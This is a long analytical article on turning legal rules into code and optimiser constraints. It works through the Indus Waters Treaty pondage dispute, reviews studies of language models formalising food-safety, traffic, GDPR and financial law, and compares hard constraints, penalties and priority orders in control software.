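| Sunday | 1.00 | 978 | 63% | 1,788 |
| Monday | 1.00 | 978 | 63% | 2,370 |
| Tuesday | 2.75 | 2,003 | 128% | 1,926 |
| Wednesday | 2.75 | 2,003 | 128% | 1,483 |
| Thursday | 2.75 | 2,003 | 128% | 1,039 |
| Friday | 2.75 | 2,003 | 128% | 596 |

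The week starts and ends with 596 cumec-hours in storage. Storage peaks at 2,808 cumec-hours at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, just before the first long burst of generation, and falls to zero at 7.45 p.m. on Friday. The plant therefore needs room for 2,808 cumec-hours, or 10.11 million cubic metres. Doubling this gives the 20.22 million that India claimed as its limit.

The release rules explain only part of this figure. The most water a plant can carry from its low-demand days to its high-demand days within a week depends on how many days it spends storing. If it stores for three days and draws down for four, it can draw down at most 30% of inflow, or 468 cumec-hours, on each of the four, for a total of 1,872. If it stores for only two days, it can hold back at most 780 on each, for a total of 1,560. If it stores for four, it can use only 1,404 over the remaining three. The limit on day-to-day carry-over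 is therefore 1,872 cumec-hours.

In India's table, storage at 8 a.m. varies by 1,774 cumec-hours, which is 95% of that limit. The other 1,034 cumec-hours come from variation within the day. Storage rises by 438 on Tuesday between 8 a.m. and the start of generation at 5 p.m., and by 596 between Friday evening and Saturday morning. Paragraph 15 applies only to daily and weekly totals, so it does not directly limit these changes.

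In India's pattern, the plant runs at full output for one hour on Monday, as it does on weekend days. This split of three low days followed by four high days allows the greatest carry-over. This does not prove that India chose the pattern to enlarge its limit, and the court did not rule on the Kiru figures. India designed the plant with a pool of 10.5 million cubic metres, about half of what it claimed the treaty would allow.

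### Same river, different demand

The calculation behind the cap is as exact as the release rule. Given the inflow, the turbines and the hours of generation, the required pondage is the difference between the highest and lowest storage in the week. But the treaty does not fix the hours of generation, which strongly affect the required pondage. The four generation patterns below use the same river, turbines and environmental flow, and all of them comply with paragraph 15.

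| Assumed pattern of generation | Required pondage (cumec-hours) | Cap (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour bursts every day, at 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. | 682 | 4.9 |
| One two-hour burst every evening | 1,071 | 7.7 |
| India's pattern | 2,808 | 20.2 |
| Hours chosen only to enlarge the pool | 3,936 | 28.3 |

With two bursts a day, the plant waits up to about 14 hours between them. During that time the river fills the store at 48.67 cumecs, the inflow minus the environmental flow, so the plant needs room for 682 cumec-hours. With one burst a day, the wait is 22 hours and the store must be larger. India's pattern also requires room for water carried over from one day to the next.

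In the last pattern, the plant stores as much water as possible from Saturday to Monday. It delays the first long burst until just before 8 a.m. on Wednesday, when the treaty's Tuesday ends, and starts the last one just after 8 a.m. on Friday. These hours make little sense as a response to demand, but the release rule allows them. If an engineer let an optimiser choose both the demand pattern and the pool size, and a larger pool was worth more, the optimiser would move towards this pattern. India's own assumption of evening generation was less extreme.

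Larger turbines have much less effect. They can use up the stored water faster, which leaves more time for storing, but the river still supplies only a fixed volume each day. In the pattern with one evening burst, doubling the turbines' capacity would raise the cap by less than 5%. Among the plants that India has notified, pool size is not closely linked to turbine capacity. The 780-megawatt Dul Hasti plant has a pool of 8 million cubic metres, while the 45-megawatt Nimo Bazgo plant has one of 9.72 million.

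The environmental flow, by contrast, lowers the cap. At Kiru, it takes 392 of the 1,560 cumec-hours that arrive each day, leaving about 75% for the plant to shift. Without it, the cap for one evening burst would be 10.0 million cubic metres instead of 7.7 million. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, if Indian law requires such a flow, India must include it in the calculation even where the treaty does not require one, because the calculation must reflect how the plant will operate. A change in India's environmental law could therefore alter a limit that India owes to Pakistan.

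### What each side took the cap to mean

Pakistan first argued that the minimum mean discharge at the site alone set the cap at one specific volume, regardless of the size of the turbines or the pattern of demand. This version would have been easy to encode, because India could not have changed the cap by changing its plans for the plant.

India had long included the turbines and the expected load in its calculations. It maintained that the treaty let it decide both, provided the plant could comply with paragraph 15. In a 2013 letter about Ratle, another plant on the Chenab, India's commissioner for the Indus wrote that Pakistan could not object to generation "in any pattern" if the plant met that condition.

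India had practical reasons for wanting this freedom. A hydropower plant can start and stop quickly, so a grid operator may use it to cover a failed power station or a sudden change in demand. India has also argued that the growth of wind and solar power makes this flexibility more valuable. One plant serves only a small part of a large grid's demand, and that part may change over the plant's life. Kiru's 624 megawatts are less than half a per cent of the capacity of India's northern grid. A fixed daily schedule could therefore be a poor description of how such a plant runs.

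A weakness of India's reading is that the words "only sufficient magnitude" would have very little effect on the design. If any pattern that satisfies paragraph 15 is acceptable, paragraph 8(c) allows whatever volume the most extreme pattern produces, which at Kiru is about 28 million cubic metres.

A five-member court of arbitration considered these readings in a case that Pakistan began in 2016. On 8 August 2025 the court decided by four votes to one that the turbines and the expected load count, as India had argued. But it required a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of both. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which acts as the court's secretariat, reports that the court was unanimous on every other point.

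That left open how to tell a realistic projection from an inflated one. Pakistan accepted the award but worried that the new test would have "few teeth", and asked the court to define it more tightly. The court held a hearing in February 2026 and issued a supplementary award on 15 May.

### What counts as a realistic projection

The May award starts from the treaty's definition of pondage. Storage has to be just large enough for genuine changes in the turbines' discharge. The court says that a designer who first picks a volume and then invents changes to justify it inverts "the logic of the Treaty". The expected load must match how the plant will operate and what the power system needs from it. Compliance with paragraph 15 is necessary but does not show that a projection is realistic.

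The court also gave India a way to satisfy the test without a detailed justification. It will presume that a projection is realistic if the plant supplies power at times of peak demand every day and week, and divides its output among the days of the week in line with actual demand. India may use another pattern only if it provides specific supporting data. For example, India might show that a plant will serve a remote town or stabilise the grid when wind and solar output falls.

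This presumption is the part of the test closest to something an engineer could program. The grid's recorded demand would replace the operator's assumption as the input. The Grid Controller of India, which records the figures, belongs to India's Ministry of Power, so the data are not fully independent of the regulated party. Still, an outsider can check an hourly record of a whole grid more easily than a forecast for a single plant.

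Pakistan had used such records to argue that plants should follow the same schedule every day. In 18 weeks of dry-season data, average weekend demand was 99% of the weekly average and weekday demand was 101%. The court was not persuaded that this justified a general rule. The averages did not show fluctuations that a particular plant may be built to meet. Weekend demand had ranged from 93% to 103% of the average, and in five of the 18 weeks it was higher than weekday demand.

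The court also rejected several of Pakistan's other proposals. Pakistan wanted the calculation to assume that one turbine was out of service for maintenance and that the others ran at their most efficient output, which is below their maximum. With assumptions like these, Pakistan had calculated a cap for Kiru of 4.20 to 7.72 million cubic metres. The court replied that a plant's actual operation differs from its ideal operation, and that a projection should neither inflate nor deflate the cap.

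Applying the standard still requires judgement, because the award sets no numerical test for how closely a plant's schedule must follow the grid's demand. Two bursts of generation a day and one burst every evening could both plausibly meet the presumption, but at Kiru the first leads to a cap of 4.9 million cubic metres and the second to 7.7 million. The award does make India's pattern for Kiru harder to defend without further evidence, since Pakistan's data show no regular drop in demand that would explain two or three days of low generation in a row.

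When the two countries disagree, India has to prove that its design complies. This makes sense when a limit depends on an input the regulated party chooses, because India knows what it plans to do with the plant and Pakistan does not. The treaty also requires India to send its calculations and design data at least six months before construction starts. The court treated that as a minimum and urged much earlier contact, while India can still change the design.

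Operating records could be a better test because they show how much storage a plant uses, but the court made no finding on the data Pakistan submitted. Pakistan had analysed Indian logbooks from two existing plants and argued that one of them, Baglihar on the Chenab, used less than 30% of its pool 99% of the time. The court said that the data raised "considerable questions and concerns". The records lacked inflow figures, and Pakistan had not measured usage consistently.

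The tolerance in paragraph 17 also complicated the measurement. An analyst can subtract the entire net change in storage over a week, as Pakistan did, or only the part that exceeds the tolerance. The Permanent Court of Arbitration notes that the second method, like some other possible choices, gives higher usage figures.

Of 20 Indian plants with storage pools, only four have pools larger than 90% of the maximum that India calculated, but Baglihar and Ratle are both at 99%. The court warned that a pool well below India's stated maximum may still be too large, because India may have calculated the maximum incorrectly.

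### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

The court held that India cannot satisfy the cap in paragraph 8(c) by building a larger pool and promising never to use the excess. The cap is a design limit that applies before construction, and a commitment to "operational restraint" does not replace it, even though the plant's daily water releases could be identical to those of a smaller, lawful plant.

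India had argued in an earlier dispute that the treaty's design limits do not rest on the assumption that India will break the operating rules. But the negotiating record shows that Pakistan worried about this. In August 1959 its representatives asked the World Bank how much harm India could do "should she operate the structures malevolently".

The size of the pool limits that harm whatever the operator intends. At the low flow in the Kiru calculation, a pool of 20.22 million cubic metres could hold back the entire river for about 86 hours. The 10.5 million cubic metre pool that India designed could do so for about 45 hours, and a 7.7 million cubic metre pool for about 33. Stopping the river for even one full treaty day would violate paragraph 15. A smaller pool does not prevent a violation, but it shortens the longest possible one.

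In an optimiser, too, the release rule is a line in the specification that someone can delete or switch off, while the reservoir's capacity is a physical limit, and a plan that ignores it will fail when the reservoir is full. However, this protects Pakistan only if the builder follows the treaty's limit on reservoir size when building the dam. If the dam is built too large, Pakistan has to rely on the operating rules again.

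The court acknowledged that design and operation are partly linked. The projected load has to match the plant's real operation, so it must take account of paragraph 15, and this can reduce the cap on the pool. But obeying an operating rule cannot justify a pool that is too large for the expected load.

### India's absence and the suspended treaty

India has not taken part in these proceedings. It disputes the court's competence, and in 2016 it asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert, an engineer who would decide essentially the same technical questions. The World Bank eventually allowed both processes to go ahead. India did give the neutral expert material, including the operating logbooks that Pakistan later analysed.

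The court rejected India's objections unanimously in 2023. It then reconstructed India's views from letters, meeting records and submissions in earlier disputes, many of them from 2005 and 2006. This let the court consider India's arguments, but it could not know how India would have answered Pakistan's newer evidence on demand and storage.

On 23 April 2025, after an armed attack in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir, India announced it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended what India calls its support for cross-border terrorism. The court ruled in June 2025 that this did not affect its competence. India has continued to reject the court's authority. In June 2026, IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) reported that India's foreign ministry had called a recent award by the "illegally constituted" court null and void.

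On 31 August 2026 the court ruled on the suspension itself. It held that India must uphold the treaty and limit work on a hydropower plant in Kashmir, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) identifies the plant as Ratle. CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* (2026) reports two projects rather than one.

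The decision was unanimous, but India rejected it and insisted that the treaty remained suspended (Sam, *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*). India's position had not changed by 10 October 2026, when Business Standard published *The river in between*.

The constraints in paragraph 15 are as clear as before, but the court holds that they bind India, while the Indian government holds that they are suspended. An engineer who maintains the software for an Indian plant on the Chenab therefore cannot use better mathematics to decide whether to apply them. The neutral expert should rule on India's projects by July 2027, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026).

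## How reliably people and language models turn law into formal rules

The Indus Waters Treaty's release rule is easy to encode because its drafters wrote it as arithmetic. Before most legal provisions can be encoded, someone has to decide what they cover, when they stop applying and what their terms mean. People who make these decisions independently tend to produce different rules. Language models can now draft a formal version in under a minute, but researchers have seldom asked lawyers whether the drafts are correct.

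### From a sentence to a condition

A formal rule is a condition that a machine can evaluate as true or false from the data it has. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) gives a typical source text, a Canadian provision on labels for prepackaged food that comes wholly from abroad. If the label names the Canadian business responsible for the food, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French. This requirement does not apply if the label shows the food's geographic origin in accordance with another subsection.

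An encoder first has to fix the scope, which here is wholly foreign food whose label names a Canadian business. The exception then removes labels that show an origin. To apply it, the encoder has to follow the cross-reference, because the other subsection determines what counts as showing an origin. Terms such as "consumer prepackaged food" need definitions too. The result looks like this:

wholly foreign AND names a Canadian business AND NOT origin shown → "Imported by/for" required

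Hassani and colleagues asked language models to translate such provisions. One model-written version of the label rule required a label to give the business's name and address whenever it did not show the origin. This turned a condition of the rule into a duty and dropped the real duty. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the rule, but testing the rule on a few labels reveals it. None of the labels below shows an origin.

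| Label on foreign food | Under the provision | Under the model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Names a Canadian business after "Imported by" | Lawful | Lawful |
| Names a Canadian business without "Imported by" | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Names no Canadian business | Lawful | Unlawful |

A rule can also contradict its own exception. "Every dam must release 30 units" and "in a drought, no dam has to release 30 units" conflict during a drought. In defeasible logic, which was designed for rules with exceptions, the encoder writes both rules and states that the drought rule overrides the general one. If the encoder forgets to rank them, neither conclusion follows in a drought. A standard optimiser has no such ranking, so the encoder has to express the exception as arithmetic. For example, the Kishenganga plant's minimum release falls when the river's inflow does.

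### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, in this narrower sense, fixes the test in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "reasonable", "safe" or "as far as practicable", leaves a court or official to decide whether someone's conduct was good enough in the circumstances.

Standards are hard to encode because their text does not contain the information a machine needs to apply them. A programmer could define a safe distance between cars as a two-second gap, which is about 56 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. A machine can check that rule, but the required gap is the same on dry asphalt and on ice, so some careful drivers would break the rule and some dangerous ones would obey it.

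Language models often err in the other direction, by leaving vague legal terms undefined. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had a model translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. For phrases such as "safe distance", the model tended to write a condition like "safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)" without defining what distance is safe. That is faithful to the law, but a car's software cannot evaluate the condition until somebody supplies a number.

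Whoever supplies that number makes a policy decision. Drafters often leave terms open so that a law can cover situations they did not foresee. In the Indus dispute, the requirement for a "realistic" projection became easier to program only after the court added its presumption about peak demand.

Precise words can also mislead an encoder. Irish law requires an applicant for citizenship to have lived in the country continuously for a year. An encoder might reasonably write this as zero days abroad, but in 2019 Ireland's Court of Appeal read the requirement in light of its purpose and allowed up to six weeks (42 days) of foreign travel, a limit that does not appear in the statute. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a similar difficulty with a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers some vehicles, but people can disagree about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy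 cars.

### Separate encoders, the same law

A speed limit is about as precise as law gets, so it is a good test of whether programmers encode the same law in the same way. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues ran such a test for *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper they presented at a Stanford conference (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed and asked them to automate enforcement of the limit (Oxford Uehiro Centre). The programmers worked separately, and the number of tickets their software issued varied widely.

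Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which programmers had two weeks to write software that issued speeding tickets, using speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Others also received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Some of those who followed the letter of the law found that their software issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

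For example, suppose the computer records the speed once a second and the car exceeds the limit for ten minutes without a break. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, while one that counts the whole stretch as an offence issues one. If the car was never more than 4 miles an hour over the limit, a program with a tolerance of 5 miles an hour issues none. All three results are defensible, because the law was written for police officers with speed guns and didn't need to define when one offence ends and the next begins.

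Some of this disagreement doesn't matter to an optimiser. If software must keep a vehicle at or below 55 miles an hour at every moment, there are no offences to count. How offences are counted does matter if the limit is a soft constraint, because a penalty for each second over the limit favours slowing down again quickly, while a single penalty for each incident is the same however long the breach lasts.

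Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that people would enforce them with some leniency. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Hartzog and colleagues recommend that an agency which automates one part of enforcement deliberately keep human judgement in another. If an engineer instead builds the usual leniency into a planning rule, the optimiser will use it up, just as it would use up the 10% tolerance in the Indus treaty. If the engineer sets the limit in a 55 zone to 60 because drivers occasionally drift to 58, the optimiser will plan for 60.

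Beyer (2023) notes in *Can We Harness AI?* that the programmers in this experiment were computer science students, so lawyers might have agreed more. In a small Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants separately translated four exceptions in the Copyright Act into a language for defeasible logic. They already worked together on a project to encode legislation, and they had up to seven and a half hours for the task. On average, their code was 4.27% similar.

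The next week they met for two hours to agree on names and meanings for the basic terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the Act. This time the similarity was 57.64%. Much of the first week's difference probably came from vocabulary, since encoders who name the same concept differently produce different code even if they read the law the same way. The second week's sections may also have been easier to encode consistently, and three people is a small sample.

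Even after the meeting, the encoders made different choices where the statute was vague or grammatically ambiguous, or where it listed examples without making clear what else belonged on the list. Similar encodings can also be wrong, because three encoders can misread the law in the same way. The researchers therefore treated legal review and code checking as separate steps. Results appeared to improve significantly in a later experiment that used a stricter encoding method.

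Encoding law is slow as well as uncertain. By one anecdotal estimate, a proficient encoder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day. Mistakes can also be expensive. Australia's automated "robodebt" system contained legal errors, raised hundreds of thousands of wrong welfare debts and led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Some governments are experimenting with drafting a law and its code together, so that drafters can find ambiguities while they can still change the text.

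### What language models omit and invent

Language models are attractive mainly because they can write the first draft, which is slow to do by hand. Hassani and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each translate 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin, a format that describes what software should do in steps beginning "Given", "When" and "Then". Programmers can link these steps to automatic tests. Ten University of Ottawa students, from senior undergraduates to doctoral candidates, each rated 12 of the 60 specifications, so each specification was rated twice, for 120 assessments in total.

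Students gave the specifications one of the top two ratings for relevance in 95% of assessments and for completeness in 94%. But the second-highest completeness rating, "mostly complete", allows minor omissions, and omitting one clause from a legal rule may make it a different rule. Students rated the specification fully complete in 90 of 120 assessments, so they noticed something missing in a quarter of them.

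Of their 30 comments on completeness, 13 were about missing steps, 8 about whole requirements that the model had left out, and 4 about missing variants, such as a type of meat. Of their 30 comments on relevance, 16 were about material that was off topic or that the model had invented.

In one case, the model invented a requirement when formalising a rule that inspectors must determine the quantity of a liquid on the assumption that it is at 20 °C. Under the rule, an inspector can measure the volume at any temperature and correct the figure. The model's version required the liquid itself to be at 20 °C, and added a system that displayed a warning and refused to record the measurement at any other temperature. If an optimiser used this version, a bottling plant would have to pay for heating or cooling that the law does not require.

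Hassani and colleagues consider omitted requirements more dangerous than invented ones. Reviewers can spot an invented requirement more easily, while software that lacks a requirement can still pass every test derived from the incomplete specification.

Other experiments found more specific weaknesses. Zin and colleagues used 20 traffic rules, all about the solid white line on German roads. One rule set aside a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left, but a direct translation required traffic to do both. The model also tended to turn rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, because ordinary Prolog has no built-in way to express time. It captured many exceptions that began with "unless", but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules took priority.

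Cross-references are another weak point. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) used GPT-5 to derive software requirements from the full text of two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The program missed 36 of the 232 cross-references in the GDPR and 44 of the 350 in the AI Act. Because it processed each clause separately, it could also find a reference but fail to resolve it. One derived requirement reads "The system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which a programmer cannot implement without looking up those paragraphs in the law.

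The same program was much better at finding the relevant clauses. It wrongly marked 61 of the GDPR's 398 clauses and 113 of the AI Act's 574 as containing a software requirement. The reported accuracy implies that it missed only about six relevant clauses in the GDPR and almost none in the AI Act. For a company worried about missing rules, false alarms are the better kind of error, since a person can discard them. However, requirements engineers with no formal legal training decided which clauses counted as relevant.

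### Who decided that a translation was correct

A translation can fail because the code doesn't run, which a computer can detect, or because it runs but encodes the law incorrectly, which someone has to judge. All of these experiments checked more than whether the code ran, but they differed in who judged the results and how.

In the food-safety experiment, software engineering students judged the specifications without agreed correct answers to compare them with, so the results measure how good the specifications looked to the students. The statistical test of agreement checked only whether one student in a pair rated systematically higher than the other, so a pair could disagree on many specifications and still pass. Students flagged three specifications as implausible, but for two of these, only one of the two raters did so.

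Nair and Anish had the six requirements engineers rate all 1,091 derived requirements from 1 to 5. Correctness scored lowest of all the measures, averaging 3.74 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act. The lower scores were mainly on clauses that granted rights or contained exceptions or conditions. The model also wrote a plain-language explanation for each requirement. These explanations scored above 4.9 for clarity, and the raters found all of them plausible.

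In a separate survey of 25 practitioners, the explanations significantly increased respondents' confidence in acting on the requirements. This is worrying because a clear and plausible explanation of a wrong requirement could make a reader more likely to adopt it.

Nair and Anish cite one system, XTRAREG, that a legal expert did assess. It extracted requirements from two rights in the GDPR, the right to see one's data and the right to move it elsewhere. Against 108 requirements that experts had extracted, its correctness was 81.8% for the first right and 85.7% for the second. This is the most direct evidence of legal accuracy among these results, though it covers two articles of one law.

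Zin and colleagues compared three methods of translating the 20 rules into Prolog with GPT-4.1. Human experts graded each translation for whether it ran, matched the meaning of the rule and included all of its logic. With 19 worked examples, direct translation got 12 rules right, and translation from a simplified form of English got 11. The third method used no examples but led the model through four stages: identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene, map it to logic and write the code. It got 15 right.

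The staged method's advantage over direct translation may be luck. It succeeded on four rules where direct translation failed, and the reverse happened on one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. All three methods failed on the same three rules, one of which forbids a driver to begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line.

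The test was also easier than encoding a statute from scratch, because the rules came from German court decisions in which judges had already settled much of what the road sign meant. Even a translation graded correct might not be usable by a car. One rule allows overtaking if the driver keeps a "sufficient distance" from others, and the graders accepted two of its three translations even though the law gives no figure for that distance.

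These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they probably make fewer errors. Better models may still not remove the need for review, because some of the errors concern information that the legal text does not contain.

### From statutes to a solver

A formal rule can still be far from the form an optimiser needs. The closest attempt, *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026), used a language model to encode Taiwanese financial law for a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions at once. It used 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had imposed a penalty.

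Their program first uses the solver to check whether the encoded laws are consistent with one another. It then adds the facts of the case and the condition that no penalty applies. The solver should find no solution, because the regulator did penalise the firm. If it finds one, the model has to revise the code. Finally, the program keeps the law fixed and searches for the smallest change to the facts that would have avoided the penalty.

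A manual review of the code's logic and its match with the case found that the model's first attempt was correct in 75 of 87 cases (86.2%). Typical errors included fines that did not fall to zero when they should have and sets of conditions that contradicted each other. The consistency checks can catch some of these errors without a lawyer. But every case ended in a penalty, so the checks cannot test whether an encoding would also punish firms that had obeyed the law.

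One of the cases, about an insurer, shows how an encoding can pass these checks and still lead to poor advice. The law classifies insurers by the ratio of their own capital to their risk capital, and this insurer's ratio was 111%, in the 50% to 150% band. For that band, the encoded rule requires the insurer to carry out an improvement plan. It also requires two other measures, the removal of a person and an approval concerning assets. The insurer had submitted a plan but had not carried it out. The solver found that a single change, carrying out the plan, would restore compliance.

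The case description did not mention the other two measures, so the program left their values open. The solver could then assume both measures without penalty, and they did not appear in its answer. The definition of a small change is also doubtful. Every altered fact counts the same unless someone sets different weights, so raising the insurer's capital to 200% would also count as a single change, even though an accountant would see a large difference between that and the solver's answer.

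For this last step, Hsia and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they used the solver's own result as the correct answer. Their comparison with a language model working alone is more informative. Of the 87 cases, 63 were solvable, and the researchers had made the other 24 unsolvable by adding contradictions. The model classified only 29 of the 87 correctly and labelled 50 of the solvable ones impossible. This supports using the language model to write the conditions and a solver to reason with them.

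Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *little m*, tested an agent that writes full optimisation models. It reads a description and diagram of an industrial process, proposes a strategy for the user to approve, and then writes the decisions, objective and constraints. They compared its output on 50 textbook problems with reference models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.733 for decisions, 0.518 for objectives and 0.418 for constraints. Two general-purpose language models scored slightly lower on constraints, at 0.389 and 0.395.

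The scores measure similarity in symbols and wording, so a correct constraint in an unfamiliar form loses points. Eight specialists compared the three systems on 20 of the problems and preferred the agent's constraints 52% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Nobody ran the models in a solver, and the constraints concerned physics and operating limits, not law. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about legal accuracy, but every system did worst on constraints, and a legal rule would usually be written as a constraint.

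Ye and colleagues also removed some information about the process and its limits from the descriptions, and the agent's score for constraints fell from 0.418 to 0.314. The score rose to 0.423 when the agent could question a simulated user, who revealed a missing fact only in reply to a relevant question. An agent might recover missing legal rules in the same way by asking an operator which permits apply to a plant, if the operator knows the answer.

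### Agents that read the law as they act

A different approach is to leave the law in its original wording and have an AI agent interpret it whenever the agent acts. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues introduced this idea in *Law-Following AI: Designing Agents to Obey Human Laws*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields discussed the proposal in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus.

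The main attraction of an agent that consults the law directly is that it could in principle apply any law, including one that took effect that morning, while encoded rules cover only the laws that somebody has translated. It could also apply a standard such as "safe distance" to an icy road without anyone fixing a number in advance. But the agent first has to find the right law, and the missed cross-references in the GDPR suggest that this can fail. It may also overstate what the law requires, as the language model working alone did in the Taiwanese insurance case when it treated recommendations as duties and listed financial risks as violations.

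Strict obedience may be undesirable when the law is badly drafted, or when its drafters relied on officials to ignore trivial breaches. Hartzog and colleagues make the second point about enforcement, and it applies to obedience too. An agent that interprets the law by its purpose could avoid some absurd results, but it would exercise discretion that the law gives to a court or an official. Encoding a rule also involves exercising that discretion, but a person makes the choice once and can defend it.

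Encoding a law is more predictable than having an agent read it. A minimum release of 30 in the specification stays 30 in every run, so a dam operator can calculate its cost before the season starts. An agent's reading may change with the wording of a request, the documents it retrieves or the version of the model. Zin and colleagues used a setting that removes random variation, but Nair and Anish could not adjust it in GPT-5. No such setting prevents a new model from reading a law differently.

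Encoded rules are also easier to audit. A lawyer can review a rule before use, a tester can try it on examples like the three food labels, and software can check it while the system runs. With an agent, an auditor has to examine each decision. The agent's explanation helps only partly, since the raters of the GDPR requirements found every explanation plausible, even those for requirements they scored as incorrect.

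A solver that clears an electricity market every five minutes cannot take a statute as input, so an agent's interpretation has to become a number, an equation or a veto before it can affect the plan. If the agent interprets "as far as practicable" as a release of 25 this week, the operator can record that figure and the reasons for it, and a lawyer can reject it. People can therefore check the interpretation, and the solver applies it consistently.

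Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose a similar division for drug manufacturing, though they consider how to reliably translate regulations into executable constraints an open research problem. In their design, a formal model of the process determines which steps may happen next, and a language model does the work within each step. When a batch has a defect, the language model classifies it as minor, major or critical, and a critical defect requires a notice to the regulator. The software can ensure that a critical classification leads to a notice, but it cannot detect when the language model has misclassified a critical defect as minor.

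## Hard limits, penalties and priority orders

Someone who turns a law into a formal rule must also decide how strongly it binds. Two reasonable rules can together require more water than the river holds. An engineer can make a rule a hard constraint, add a penalty for breaking it, or rank it against the other rules. These methods may give the same plan in ordinary conditions, but they can give very different ones in a drought or an emergency.

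### Three formulas and one drought

Let z be a plan, J(z) its cost and V(z) the amount by which it breaks a rule, such as the shortfall below a minimum release. If the plan obeys the rule, V(z) is zero. A hard constraint excludes every plan that breaks the rule:

minimise J(z) subject to V(z) = 0

A soft constraint permits a breach but charges a penalty weight, w, for each unit of it:

minimise J(z) + w V(z)

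A priority order deals with the rules one level at a time. With two ranked rules, the software takes these steps:

1. Find the smallest achievable V₁(z).
2. Among the plans that achieve it, find the smallest V₂(z).
3. Among the plans that remain, minimise J(z).

Engineers also call this a lexicographic order, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before it considers the next.

Suppose a drought leaves the two-period dam with only 40 units of water. A unit still earns 20 in the first period and 60 in the second. The law requires the dam to release 50 units in total, 30 in the first period for fish and 20 in the second for a town. Both releases pass through the turbines.

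| How the rules enter | Release for fish | Release for the town | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as hard constraints | No plan | No plan | None |
| Penalty weights of 100 (fish) and 70 (town) | 20 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Priority order, fish first | 30 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Priority order, town first | 20 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Fish rule dropped, town rule hard | 0 | 40 | 2,400 |

With penalties, the fish bear the whole shortage even though their rule has the larger weight. Once the fish have 20 units, giving them another loses 40 in revenue and adds 70 in penalties for the town, a total of 110, but removes only 100 in penalties for the fish. The fish would come first only if the weight on their rule exceeded 110.

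### When no plan is lawful

*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that a controller has no action to send to the equipment when its optimisation problem becomes infeasible, so a backup controller has to take over. Even if the rules don't contradict each other, a disturbance, a poor measurement or an error in the model may put the plant in a state from which it cannot meet every limit. Low inflow is enough to cause this in a reservoir. RiverWare's *About Preemptive Linear Goal Programming* (2026), a help page for a river-modelling program, gives the example of minimum lake levels that conflict with minimum outflows.

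An infeasible result shows a planning team that its constraints conflict, and a team with a day to spare can take that conflict to a regulator. A controller that must act within seconds needs a way to relax some constraints instead. In *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) separate physical limits, which the software must never relax, from limits it may relax when no plan satisfies them all. They report that several commercial control packages simply dropped the lowest-ranked constraints.

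Dropping a rule can do far more damage than relaxing it. In the drought, an optimiser without the fish rule sends all 40 units to the second period and the fish get nothing, although the dam could have given them 20 without leaving the town short. Vada and colleagues instead compute the smallest possible breach of each rule, in order of priority. Drafters can sometimes avoid the problem by writing an exception into the limit, as the court did for the Kishenganga plant.

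### When a penalty works like a hard limit

A penalty yields a plan whenever the physical limits allow one, but the optimiser will break the rule if doing so improves the objective by more than the penalty. An exact penalty prevents this by producing the same plan as a hard constraint if the rule can be satisfied, and it still produces a plan if the rule can't be.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied the idea to model predictive control, the usual industrial name for receding-horizon control. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the condition as a theorem. The weight on each unit of violation must exceed the largest shadow price among the softened constraints. The theorem covers convex problems that have a best plan and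 well-defined shadow prices. In a convex problem, each further unit of violation gains no more than the one before, so if the first unit gains less than its penalty, every later unit does too.

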